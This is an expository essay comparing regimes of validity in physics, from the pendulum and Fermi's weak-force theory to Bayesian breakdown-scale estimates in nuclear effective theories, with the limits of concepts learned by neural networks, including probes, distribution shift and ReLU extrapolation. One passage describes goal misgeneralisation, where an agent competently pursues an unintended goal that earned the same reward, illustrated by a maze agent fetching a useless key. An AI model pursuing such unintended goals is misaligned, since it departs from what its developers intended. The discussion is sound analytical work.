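# Regimes of validity for learned concepts, and how they fail out of distribution

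## What it means for a learned concept to have a regime of validity

Most scientific theories work over a limited range of conditions. Newtonian mechanics gives the momentum of an orbiting planet to within one part in a hundred million, but its prediction is about 0.5% too low for a particle moving at a tenth of the speed of light and 13% too low at half the speed of light. Physicists call the range in which a theory's predictions are good enough its regime of validity, and for many theories they can estimate where that range ends before any experiment reaches those conditions.

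Neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind most current AI, also learn distinctions from data, such as between a pedestrian and a lamp post, or between a helpful answer and a merely flattering one. Each of these distinctions is a learned concept, and it works over some range. The engineers who train a network do not write down its concepts, so they do not write down where the concepts stop working. It is an open question whether anyone can find those limits in something like the way physicists find the limits of their theories.

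### Quantity, tolerance and conditions

To state a regime of validity, one has to specify a quantity to predict, a maximum error, and the conditions under which the prediction stays within that error.

Gravity pulls a pendulum's bob back towards its lowest point with a force mg sin θ, where m is the bob's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle from the vertical. The exact equation of motion has no solution in elementary functions, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, measured in radians. The motion then becomes a simple oscillation with period 2π√(ℓ/g), where ℓ is the pendulum's length, so wide and narrow swings take the same time. The replacement works for small θ because sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + …, and the later terms are smaller still. Keeping only the first term overstates the force by a fraction of roughly θ²/6.

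| Angle (for the period, the widest angle of the swing) | Force overstated by | Period understated by |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 30° | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 60° | 21% | 7% |
| 90° | 57% | 15% |

The small-angle approximation gives the force on a pendulum to within 1% up to about 14 degrees and to within 5% up to about 31. Its error in the period stays within 1% up to 23 degrees, because the bob spends much of each swing at angles smaller than the widest one. These boundaries depend on the error a person chooses to accept, since the error grows smoothly with the angle and the pendulum's behavior doesn't change abruptly at any of them.

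If a pendulum bob on a string is released from above the horizontal, the string goes slack and the bob falls freely, so neither the exact equation with sin θ nor the small-angle approximation describes its motion. Physicists have a general method for locating limits of validity by comparing the sizes of successive corrections. The method gives a breakdown scale, which is the value of some physical quantity at which those corrections become equally large.

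Engineers apply the same ideas when they test computer simulations against experiments. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) defines validation as finding out whether the real system's quantity of interest lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, with the tolerance set by the model's intended use. Similarly, for chemical regulation, the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) states that a model that predicts a substance's properties from its structure should come with a defined endpoint (the property in question), a defined domain of applicability and measures of how well it predicts. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) warns, based on experience with such models, that even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions in certain conditions.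 Assessors should therefore repeat the assessment whenever the purpose changes.

The conditions cause the most trouble, because people can only list the ones they have thought of. The National Research Council illustrates this with an experiment in which someone drops a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from heights of up to 60 metres, fits a model of gravity and air resistance, and then wants to predict the drop time of a softball from 100 metres. The height is plainly an extrapolation, but it is less clear whether the ball is one too. On a chart of radius against density, the softball sits inside the triangle formed by the three tested balls, but its surface may be smoother or rougher than theirs, which would affect drag. A cautious engineer would trust the model only for the three tested balls between 10 and 60 metres, while a bolder one would accept any ball inside the triangle.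 The chapter describes a rigorous mathematical definition of the domain of applicability as an unsolved problem.

In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the domain of a model learned from data also has no unique, universal definition, and they try four. The first counts a material as inside the domain if it is chemically similar to the training materials. The second requires the model's error on a single case to fall below a threshold. The third applies a threshold to the errors of a group of cases, and the fourth requires the model's estimates of its own uncertainty to be accurate for the group. Groups matter because a model can be right about one case by luck. The paper also points out that "within the range of the data" can be misleading. If the training points lie on a circle, the smallest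 convex region containing them includes the empty middle, where there are no training data.

### What a network has learned

In supervised learning, people supply inputs paired with labels, such as photographs marked "stop sign" or "no stop sign". A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss. A language model begins its training in nearly the same way, with the next piece of a text as the label. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and its environment returns a number called the reward instead of a label. The training algorithm then changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase reward over time. Both methods score the network's outputs or actions, so they don't directly determine which concept inside the network produces the good scores.

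The claim that a network "has learned a concept" can mean several things. The least demanding is that its outputs sort cases correctly. Most benchmarks measure this, and a system can do it with little or no internal model of the concept. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It seems unhelpful to credit that program with a model of the game. Its regime of validity is the set of move sequences in the table, which doesn't include games on a four-by-four board.

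A stronger meaning is that the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, encode the distinction. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations alone. For each class k, the probe computes a score w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights for that class, and it picks the class with the highest score. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied probes to an agent that had learned by reinforcement to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The probes tested whether the activations encoded, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. The agent had never been given labels for these directions. Probes with only 160 parameters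 predicted them far better than similar probes that received the raw board, which suggests that the agent, not the probe, had computed the answer.

Researchers often grade probes and other detectors by their AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives two positive cases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative cases 0.6 and 0.1. It orders three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on how rare the positives are, which is convenient when they are very rare, but it does depend on which cases are in the test set. A probe is itself a model trained on data, so it has its own regime of validity.

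*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews two standard precautions against other ways a probe can mislead. A probe may score well by memorising individual words, so researchers compare it with a control probe trained on random labels for the same words. A probe may also decode a concept that the model doesn't rely on, so Elazar and colleagues removed the decoded direction from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. Philosophers and neuroscientists make similar distinctions. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish an internal state that carries information, one that carries useful information in a format other parts of the system could use, and one that the system does use. The signal leaving the retina carries an object's identity, but it needs much more processing before a simple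 decoder could read it. A state can also be perfectly readable and play no part in behaviour. The Sokoban agent did use its encoded plans. When Bush and colleagues altered them, the agent formed and carried out different plans.

In the remaining sense, the network's behaviour pursues the concept as a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one agent in all of these ways. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's language model, a maze drawn in text and asked it to walk to a goal square. Its moves grew less accurate as the mazes got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. Probes recovered a coarse map from its activations, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The encoding was non-linear, so failure with a linear probe would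 have been poor evidence that the map was missing. When the maze had a key and a locked door blocking the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key.

### The training distribution and its shifts

A network's training examples come from a population of possible examples, and the training distribution is the probability distribution over that population. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (Geisa, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) points out that classical learning theory assumes test examples come from this same distribution. The theory's guarantees hold under that assumption. Examples from any other distribution are out of distribution, and for these the theory needs a further assumption about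 how they relate to the training examples.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs x changes while p(y | x), the probability of label y given input x, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The night images are darker, but the correct label for a stop sign is the same.

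In label shift, the classes become more or less frequent while each class looks the same as before. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives a medical example in which prevention makes an infection rarer, but patients who have it show the same signs. If a symptom appears in 80% of infected people and 10% of others, and 30% of patients have the infection, a patient with the symptom has a 77% chance of being infected. If prevention reduces the infection rate to 3%, that chance falls to 20%. A classifier that still outputs 77% is using an outdated infection rate, even though what it has learned about the disease's symptoms remains accurate.

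Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input now has a different correct label. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), it can occur where classes are relative to some frame of reference. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, Pluto's label changed even though Pluto and its orbit had not. The name "concept shift" is misleading because the change is in how the world labels things, not in the concept the network has learned.

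The definition of covariate shift assumes that the relation between input and label stays the same for new inputs. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) prove that this relation is mathematically arbitrary for inputs the training distribution does not cover. For example, any rule for labelling night-time pictures fits a purely daytime data set equally well. People believe that a stop sign is still a stop sign after dark for reasons that are not in the daytime photographs, and a network that labels night-time pictures correctly must also rely on something besides the training labels, such as its architecture or a resemblance between the two sets of images. To address this, Chen and Xia pair each new input with nearby training inputs and compare their labels. This gives a well-defined measure of shift and a bound on the error, but computing the measure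 requires labelled examples from the new conditions.

The regime of validity also differs from the training distribution. The training distribution depends on how the data were sampled, while the regime of validity depends on the model's error, so a model trained on daytime images may do perfectly well at dusk. A model can also fail on inputs from within its training distribution. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe, together with its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its makers undertake to show that it is safe. A Chinese sign falls outside that domain, so a failure there comes from using the car where it was not meant to go. A rare European sign falls inside the domain, but the detector may never have learned it from the few training images that show it. The detector may also miss a sign inside the domain because the training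 settings that gave the best overall score left it unable to recognize that sign.

### Three different failures

People use "failing out of distribution" to describe different kinds of failure, some of which have little in common. In the simplest kind, the concept still applies but the model gets it wrong. For example, a detector misses a stop sign half hidden by fog. Whether the sign is there has a definite answer that anyone can check by walking up to it, and training on more foggy photographs would probably help.

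The model may instead have learned a different concept. Suppose every stop sign in the training set was a red octagon and the network learned "red octagon". It will then report a stop sign when shown a blank red octagonal board outside a shop. That output is correct for a detector of red octagons, and training on more foggy photographs would not change it. The network needs training examples that fit one concept but not the other. If the concept is one that an agent pursues, the result is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent competently pursues an unintended goal that earned the same reward in training as the intended one.

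We can seldom tell from a single wrong answer which of these has happened. The maze agent that fetched a useless key may have misjudged whether it needed one, which would be an ordinary error about a concept that still applied. Or it may treat keys as worth having even when it doesn't need them. The 17% figure is consistent with both explanations, and choosing between them would take further evidence, such as whether the agent's activations encode that the maze has no door.

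In other cases, the correct application of the concept is itself unsettled. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body about the size of Pluto in the outer solar system. Existing usage gave some grounds for calling it a planet and some for refusing. The doubt was about the meaning of "planet", so better telescopes could not resolve it, and it was settled by a vote. A regime of validity presupposes a right answer against which to measure error, and before the vote there wasn't one. A network trained on the astronomy of 2004 would still have returned a label for Eris, probably with a confidence score.

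## How physics finds the limits of an effective theory

An effective theory describes a limited range of conditions and leaves out detail that does not matter there. For example, the ordinary theory of sound in solids treats a crystal as a continuous elastic material, and it works well for sound waves much longer than the gap between neighbouring atoms. Physicists build effective theories by a standard recipe that arranges the terms by size, so they can estimate where the theory fails.

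### Building the theory

The recipe starts with the degrees of freedom, the things whose changes the theory will describe. For sound, these are the displacements of the material at each point from its resting position. Next come the symmetries, which are changes that make no difference to the physics. Sliding a whole crystal sideways stores no energy in it, and a crystal's mirror image carries sound just as the crystal does. The physicist then writes down every term that respects the symmetries, including terms nobody has a particular reason to expect. For a sound wave of angular frequency ω this gives

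ω² = v²k² [1 + c₁(k/Λ)² + c₂(k/Λ)⁴ + …],

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength, v is the speed of sound for long waves and Λ is a fixed value of k. The sliding symmetry rules out a term without k, and the mirror symmetry rules out odd powers. Symmetry does not determine the numbers c₁ and c₂, so they have to come from measurement or from a more detailed theory.

The last step, power counting, orders the terms by size. Each successive term here has two more powers of k/Λ, so the first term dominates for long waves, and the everyday theory of sound keeps only that term. The ratio k/Λ is the expansion parameter, usually written Q.

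A row of identical balls joined by springs shows what Λ means. The exact formula for its waves is ω² = (4K/m) sin²(ka/2), where K is the stiffness of the springs, m is the mass of a ball and a is the gap between balls. If Λ is π/a, this expands into the series above with c₁ = −0.82 and c₂ = 0.27. At k = π/a, the wave is two gaps long and neighbouring balls move in opposite directions. The row cannot carry a shorter wave. Setting Λ ten times too high would give c₁ = −82 and c₂ = 2,700. Coefficients that grow like this suggest that Λ is wrong, which is useful when the exact formula is unknown.

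Particle physicists follow the same recipe with fields, one for each kind of particle. They measure mass, momentum and energy in electronvolts, usually in millions (MeV) or billions (GeV). High energies correspond to short distances, so physicists leave out fine detail by ignoring whatever happens above some energy Λ. The theory allows infinitely many terms, but Koberinski explains in *The breakdown of effective field theory in particle physics* why this is not a problem. Each term has a strength, called its coupling, that can be written as α/Λⁿ, where α is a pure number and n depends on the fields in the term. For nearly all terms n is positive, and their effects at an energy E well below Λ shrink like (E/Λ)ⁿ, so a calculation to a given precision needs only a few of them.

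The renormalisation group, a method for computing how couplings change as one gradually removes the highest-energy part of a theory, supports this. Very different detailed theories end up with the same few important couplings at low energies. Researchers have also tried the method on neural networks.

### The error from stopping early

For any quantity X that the theory predicts, the ordering of terms gives a series

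X = X_ref (c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + …).

X_ref sets the units and the overall size. Physicists often set it equal to the theory's simplest prediction, which makes c₀ equal to 1. Stopping at order k leaves out c_{k+1}Q^{k+1} and all later terms. Estimating their size requires an assumption about coefficients that nobody has calculated. Physicists usually assume naturalness, which means that the coefficients are of order one, perhaps 0.3 or 2, but not 500. If Q is 1/3 and the calculation keeps terms up to Q², the first omitted term is then about 1/27, or 4%, of the leading one.

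*Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory* (Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues, 2015) turns this rule of thumb into a probability. If the coefficients are independent draws from one distribution of unknown width, the next coefficient is no more likely to be the largest than any of the known ones. With three known coefficients, the next has a three-in-four chance of being smaller than the largest of them. If the first omitted term dominates the error, there is the same chance that the error is below that largest coefficient times Q^{k+1}.

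They tried this on collisions between neutrons and protons, using predictions that Epelbaum, Krebs and Meißner had calculated from chiral effective theory. The theory's degrees of freedom are neutrons, protons and pions. Pions are light particles that produce the longest-range part of the nuclear force. Epelbaum and his co-authors had put the theory's breakdown scale at 600 MeV. At a beam energy of 96 MeV, where Q is 0.35, five successive approximations to the cross-section (the effective target area) were 84.8, 75.1, 78.3, 77.5 and 78.0 millibarns. At 200 MeV, where Q is 0.51, they were 34.9, 35.9, 42.6, 43.2 and 42.7 millibarns.

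At 200 MeV the series had not settled by its second number, although the first two differ by only 3%. The statistical method gave a wider error than that difference suggests, with a 68% interval of ±4.7 millibarns around the second number and a 95% interval of ±12. The next correction was 6.7 millibarns, outside the 68% interval but within the 95% one.

### Fermi's theory of the weak force

In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, as an interaction in which four particles meet at a single point. In the modern theory they do not quite meet. A particle called the W boson, with a mass M of about 80 GeV, passes between one pair and the other. The amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability of the process, contains the factor 1/(M² − q²), where q² is the square of the energy and momentum that the W carries. When q² is small compared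 with M², this expands as

1/(M² − q²) = (1/M²) (1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + …).

Fermi's theory keeps only the leading term, 1. The first neglected term is q²/M² times as large, and Fermi's amplitude falls short of the full amplitude by exactly that fraction.

| Process | Size of q | First neglected term, relative to the one kept |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of a muon, a heavy relative of the electron | at most 0.106 GeV | at most 1.7 millionths |
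| Process at 40 GeV | 40 GeV | 25% |
| Process at 76 GeV | 76 GeV | 90% |
| Process at 80 GeV | 80 GeV | 100% |

At 40 GeV, keeping more terms makes Fermi's theory more accurate. A second term reduces the error in the amplitude from 25% to 6%, and a third reduces it to under 2%. At 76 GeV, it would take about 45 terms to get within 1%. From 80 GeV upwards, no number of terms is enough, because colliders produce real W bosons at that energy and a theory without a W field cannot describe them.

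The series also fails where the full factor is smooth. When two particles scatter by exchanging a W, q² is negative and the full factor becomes 1/(M² + |q²|). This factor falls smoothly through 80 GeV, but the expansion still stops converging there.

A physicist could measure the strength of Fermi's interaction, G, without knowing about the W. G is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV². Writing G as α/Λ² and setting α to 1 gives a Λ of about 290 GeV. This estimate is nearly four times too high because the W interacts weakly with other particles, so the true α is about 0.07.

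One could instead calculate the energy at which Fermi's theory contradicts itself. For a muon neutrino that hits an electron and turns into a muon, the theory gives a cross-section of G²E²/π, where E is the total energy in the centre-of-mass frame. Particles that interact only at a point can only collide head-on, and since probabilities cannot exceed one, the cross-section for head-on collisions cannot exceed 2π/E². The two expressions are equal at about 617 GeV. Above that energy, the theory in its simplest form predicts more scattering than is possible.

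Koberinski counts Fermi's theory as a classic success for estimates of this kind, because its coupling implies new physics at around 100 GeV, and the W and Z bosons have masses of roughly 80 and 92 GeV. The estimate is right to an order of magnitude, but Fermi's theory doesn't become inconsistent until more than seven times the energy at which it stops working. If a theory becomes inconsistent at some energy, new physics must appear by that energy, but it may appear at a much lower one.

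### Inferring the scale from the corrections

Physicists know the more complete theory of the nuclear force, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), which describes quarks, but solving it directly is very hard. So they try to infer the breakdown scale from the sizes of the effective theory's own corrections.

Suppose that an expansion in the pion's mass, 140 MeV, has a leading term of 1 followed by corrections of 0.3 and 0.09. Each term is 0.3 times the one before, so if the coefficients are all 1, Q is 0.3 and the breakdown scale is 140/0.3, or about 470 MeV. Real corrections shrink less regularly. If the last correction were 0.15 instead, the ratio of the first two terms would still give an estimate of 470 MeV, but the ratio of the last two would give 280 MeV.

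Bayesian inference gives a way to weigh such possibilities. It starts from prior probabilities for the unknown quantities and revises them in the light of data. Ekström and Platter (2025), in *Quantifying the breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory*, use a version with a simple formula. For each candidate breakdown scale Λ, they compute Q and divide each correction by the matching power of Q, which gives the coefficients that Λ would imply. Their prior treats the coefficients as draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The variance of the curve is itself uncertain, with about a 67% chance of lying between 1/3 and 3. With two corrections evaluated at a single momentum or mass, the probability of Λ is then proportional to

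prior(Λ) / (τ⁴Q³), where 4τ² = 2 + c₁² + c₂².

If Λ is too high, Q is small, the implied coefficients are huge, and τ⁴ makes the probability small. If Λ is too low, Q is large, the corrections should have been larger than they were, and Q³ makes the probability small. For the toy corrections of 0.3 and 0.09, with a prior that gives every doubling of Λ equal weight, the probability peaks at 467 MeV on a logarithmic scale. The 68% interval runs from roughly 280 to 740 MeV, so two corrections constrain Λ only loosely, even when they are perfectly regular.

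Analysts narrow the range by using corrections at several momenta. They can't keep adding momenta, because corrections at neighbouring ones are nearly identical. Ekström and Platter used three and warn that using more can make the answer look more precise than it is.

Physicists can also check an assumed breakdown scale by counting how often the stated intervals contain the next approximation. A 68% interval should do so about 68% of the time. Too many successes mean that the assumed scale is too low, and too few mean that it is too high. Furnstahl and colleagues ran this check on 16 of the neutron-proton predictions. Depending on the prior, the best match came at a scale 10% or 30% above the assumed 600 MeV. With only 16 cases, though, nearly every scale they tried between 540 and 900 MeV was acceptable at the 95% level.

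### Different quantities, different limits

One might expect a theory to have a single breakdown scale. In *Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for g_A and m_N*, Ekström, Phillips and colleagues (2025) applied the Bayesian method to the mass and axial coupling of the nucleon, the collective name for the proton and neutron. The axial coupling helps to determine how fast a free neutron decays. Chiral perturbation theory expresses both properties as series in the pion's mass. Computer simulations of quarks often give the pion a larger mass than it has in nature, and physicists then use the series to work back to the results for its real mass.

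For the nucleon's mass, they inferred a breakdown scale of 491 MeV, with a 68% interval from 401 to 551. For the axial coupling, it was 251 MeV (201 to 271) or 211 MeV (181 to 231), depending on which of two published sets of constants they used. The real pion's mass is 139 MeV, so Q is 0.28 for the nucleon's mass and either 0.55 or 0.66 for the axial coupling. Q³ is then about 2% for the mass and 17% or 29% for the coupling. A simulation with a 250 MeV pion would still be in the useful range for the mass, but at or past the breakdown scale for the coupling.

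Ekström and colleagues link the low number to a particle state that the theory omits, the Δ(1232), an excited form of the nucleon only about 290 MeV heavier. Physicists usually guess the breakdown scale from the rho meson (770 MeV), the lightest particle missing from the pion-only version of the theory. When the theory includes nucleons, the Δ lies at a much lower energy. But its influence depends on the quantity being calculated. The constants responsible for the large third-order correction to the axial coupling also appear in the axial current of a pair of nucleons, but they largely cancel there. Nucleon-nucleon scattering is also not very sensitive to the Δ, and estimates of the breakdown scale for scattering are near 600 MeV.

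The Δ is not among the theory's degrees of freedom, but the theory's corrections still contain information about it. Physicists fitted the constants in the series to measurements of pions scattering off nucleons, and those measurements include the effects of the Δ. The Bayesian method therefore uses both the theory's structure and data from within the theory's range of validity.

The method also finds the scale at which the coefficients look natural. Analysts then assume that successive corrections become equally large at that scale, which can be wrong. Hassanzadeh, Hoferichter and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalness scale inference in chiral perturbation theory and chiral logarithms*, examined the two scales separately in the theory that contains only pions. The scales agree for the pion decay constant, which governs how fast charged pions decay. The inferred scale is 908 MeV, and the second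 correction grows from about 1% of the first at the real pion mass to 93% at a pion mass of 908 MeV.

For one measure of how strongly two slow pions scatter, the series breaks down well before the inferred scale. One set of constants gave an inferred scale of 765 MeV, but with a pion that heavy the second correction would be nearly four times the leading term. That correction is the sum of several parts, some of which contain logarithms of the pion's mass. Each part has a natural size, but they all have the same sign, so they add up to a large correction.

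Conversely, good convergence at the real pion mass does not guarantee good convergence at larger masses, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out. Some of the logarithmic parts are large but largely cancel at the real mass, and the balance between them shifts as the mass changes. Across all the quantities the group studied, the inferred scales ranged from about 350 to 900 MeV.

### Estimates that disagree

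At very low energies, physicists can leave out even the pions. Pionless effective theory contains only nucleons that interact on contact. The pion is the lightest particle the theory omits, so its mass of about 138 MeV is the natural guess for the breakdown scale, and several teams have tested that guess.

Bub, Piarulli and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian analysis of nucleon-nucleon scattering data in pionless effective field theory*, fitted the theory's constants and its breakdown scale together to scattering data. Their 95% interval for the breakdown scale was 50 to 63 MeV in the second approximation and 72 to 89 MeV in the third. The two intervals don't overlap, and both lie far below the pion's mass. Adding terms should refine a theory's predictions without changing the energy at which missing particles begin to matter.

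Part of the disagreement might have come from the regulator, which suppresses very high momenta to keep the calculations finite. Bub and colleagues estimated the results without its effects and obtained ranges of 53 to 71 MeV and 73 to 84 MeV, which still do not overlap. They also suspected their power counting. Their series contained only even powers of Q. If odd powers also contribute, the real error at each stage is larger than the formula allows, and the fit can account for the excess only by lowering the breakdown scale. If so, the disagreement is useful because it exposes a fault in how they ordered the terms.

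Ekström and Platter used the standard power counting for this theory, and their most detailed calculation had 6 constants, compared with 26 for Bub and colleagues. Their two approximations gave overlapping intervals that contain or nearly reach the pion's mass. The result depends on the prior, since a different but reasonable assumption about the spread of the coefficients lowered the better estimate from 189 MeV to about 138 MeV.

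*The breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory in the three-nucleon sector* (2025) extends the analysis to three nucleons, using neutrons scattering off deuterons, each a proton bound to a neutron. The estimated breakdown scale is near 100 MeV, and in the third approximation its 68% interval does not overlap the one from neutron-proton scattering. The paper suggests that three-nucleon collisions may be sensitive to an effect of pion exchange that begins at half the pion's mass.

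| Data | Approximation | Median (MeV) | Interval (MeV) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleon-nucleon scattering | Second | – | 50–63 (95%) | Bub and colleagues |
| Nucleon-nucleon scattering | Third | – | 72–89 (95%) | Bub and colleagues |
| Neutron-proton scattering | Second | 154 | 61–216 (68%) | Ekström and Platter |
| Neutron-proton scattering | Third | 189 | 133–233 (68%) | Ekström and Platter |
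| Neutron-proton and neutron-deuteron | Second | 149 | 113–192 (68%) | Ekström and Platter |
| Neutron-proton and neutron-deuteron | Third | 135 | 108–166 (68%) | Ekström and Platter |

The combined figure of 135 MeV is weaker evidence for the guess based on the pion's mass than it appears, because it averages one estimate above that mass with another below it and treats the two data sets as independent.

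Chiral effective theory, which keeps the pions, shows a similar spread, again partly because of regulators. *Scattering Observables from Few-Body Densities and Application in Light Nuclei* (2026) distinguishes the breakdown scale, which depends on the lightest particles left out, from the cutoff, the momentum above which a regulator acts. The cutoff is a choice and has no physical meaning, but a poor choice can spoil the pattern from which analysts infer the breakdown scale.

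*Assessing Convergence Patterns Across Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials* (Millican, Furnstahl and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of one model of the nuclear force. With a cutoff of 500 MeV, the typical sizes of five successive coefficients were 0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. At 400 MeV they were 0.40, 0.14, 0.9, 0.35 and 0.87. The lower cutoff suppresses part of the pion exchange, and contact terms that occur only at even orders have to make up for it.

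Among models without this problem, Millican and colleagues found breakdown scales between 600 and 750 MeV, but the estimates from different orders agreed for only one family of models, at two of its cutoffs. *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory* (2026) reports that, across different models of the force, values range from below 500 MeV to about the rho meson's mass, and it adopts an average of 550 MeV. So physicists often know a breakdown scale to within a factor of about 1.5, for a given quantity and a given way of organising the calculation.

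### Can a theory reveal its own limits?

All of these estimates assume coefficients of order one. That assumption is doubtful in the Standard Model, the current theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. Most couplings matter less at low energies, but a few, called relevant couplings, matter more, and their values should be set by a positive power of Λ. The mass of the Higgs boson is one of these, so if the Standard Model is an effective theory, the Higgs mass should be Λ times a number of order one.

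The measured Higgs mass is 125 GeV. Koberinski reports that a strict reading of "order one" puts the theory's limit, Λ, at or below 1,000 GeV, while a lenient reading allows up to a million GeV, where the number that should be of order one would be about one ten-thousandth. Physicists therefore expected the Large Hadron Collider to produce new particles, but it has found none beyond the Higgs. Precise measurements have also shown no lasting sign of the small extra terms that new physics should add. By the same kind of reasoning, the absence of these terms implies that Λ is far above a million GeV, so the framework gives two incompatible limits for the same theory.

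The energy of empty space is a worse case. It should grow as the fourth power of Λ and, if it gravitates, affect the expansion of the universe. The value astronomers infer from that expansion is smaller than expected by a factor of between 10⁶⁰ and 10¹²⁰. The comparison needs general relativity as well as the Standard Model, because the energy of empty space does not affect anything the Standard Model predicts by itself.

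Koberinski concludes that the theory that replaces the Standard Model will probably not be a familiar kind of effective field theory, and that the usual methods therefore cannot determine where the Standard Model stops being valid. Koberinski reports that Manohar, and separately Rosaler and Harlander, deny that the values of couplings at the scale Λ have the physical meaning the argument depends on. They treat the Higgs mass as a number to be measured, so in their view no prediction has failed. Koberinski replies that this defends the theory by giving up the claim that we can learn anything from it about its successor.

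Many physicists have instead kept the framework and dropped naturalness. But naturalness was the reason for expecting unknown high-energy physics to have only small effects at low energies. Williams argues that giving it up also means giving up separation of scales, the property that fine detail can change without materially changing coarse behaviour. Franklin disagrees and explains the success of these theories by a property defined without reference to a successor theory. Ruetsche makes the more general point that nobody can guarantee the next theory will fit the framework.

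The two troubled cases weaken the Bayesian estimates less than this may suggest. In the argument from the Higgs mass, physicists draw a conclusion about Λ from a single coefficient, which can be small by accident or for a reason nobody has found. The nuclear estimates use several corrections at several momenta, and analysts can check the estimates against the next order. Koberinski also accepts that the framework has had successes, including Fermi's theory and theories that treat solids as continuous materials. The length at which these theories of solids are predicted to break down matches the spacing of the atoms.

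The direction of the error also matters. The Standard Model has kept working beyond the energy at which naturalness suggested it would fail, which is puzzling but harmless to anyone using its predictions. The axial coupling is more worrying in practice because the customary guess of 770 MeV for the limit was about three times too high, so someone relying on it could trust the theory at energies where it fails.

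Some limits of an effective theory do not show up in its corrections. The W boson and the Δ both have small effects at low energies, which careful measurements can detect. By contrast, the formula for the period of a pendulum on a string fails for swings wider than 90 degrees, because the string goes slack above the horizontal, but no measurement of smaller swings, however precise, would show this. The formula is a series in the widest angle of the swing, 1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …, which converges for every angle below 180 degrees, and in swings of up to 90 degrees the string stays taut and behaves exactly like a rigid rod.

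## What neural networks do beyond their training data

A trained neural network returns an answer for every possible input. Where it had no training data, the answer depends on its architecture, the training algorithm and how people encode the inputs as numbers. Together these give the network its inductive bias, a tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

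Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) isolated the effect of input encoding in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*. They trained small networks to rate two-letter words 1 if the letters matched, as in AA, and 0 otherwise. None of the training words contained Y or Z. Most people who see such examples will accept YY and reject YZ. The networks showed no sign of making this distinction when each letter had its own input. When each letter was instead encoded as a random pattern of three active inputs out of 26, the networks on average rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though they did not separate them perfectly.

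If Y has its own input, that input is zero throughout training, so the algorithm never adjusts the weights attached to it and the rating of YY depends on random starting values. With the three-input patterns, Y usually shares inputs with familiar letters. Brugiapaglia and colleagues also prove more generally that YY and YZ must receive the same rating, apart from random variation between training runs, if swapping Y and Z in the second position leaves the training data unchanged and the algorithm has no built-in reason to treat the two letters differently.

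### Continuing in a straight line

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a kink. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is therefore also made of straight pieces, and beyond the last kink it follows a single line forever. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network starts to follow a straight line soon after the input leaves the training range, in any direction away from the origin.

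Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, work through a network fitted to x² between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so beyond 3 an idealised network continues along the tangent, 6x − 9. A real network's final slope is only roughly 6.

| x | True value, x² | Tangent, 6x − 9 | Prediction too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 1% |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 25% |
| 30 | 900 | 171 | 81% |
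| 200 | 40,000 | 1,191 | 97% |

The error is exactly (x − 3)², the term that the tangent omits from x² = 9 + 6(x − 3) + (x − 3)². It resembles the first omitted term in an effective theory, and its size can be estimated from the training data. Between −3 and 3, the slope of x² rises steadily from −6 to 6. Assuming that it keeps rising at the same rate, one can calculate the error at 6 without any data beyond 3. The network's last piece cannot curve to match, however, and the data do not guarantee that the assumption is right.

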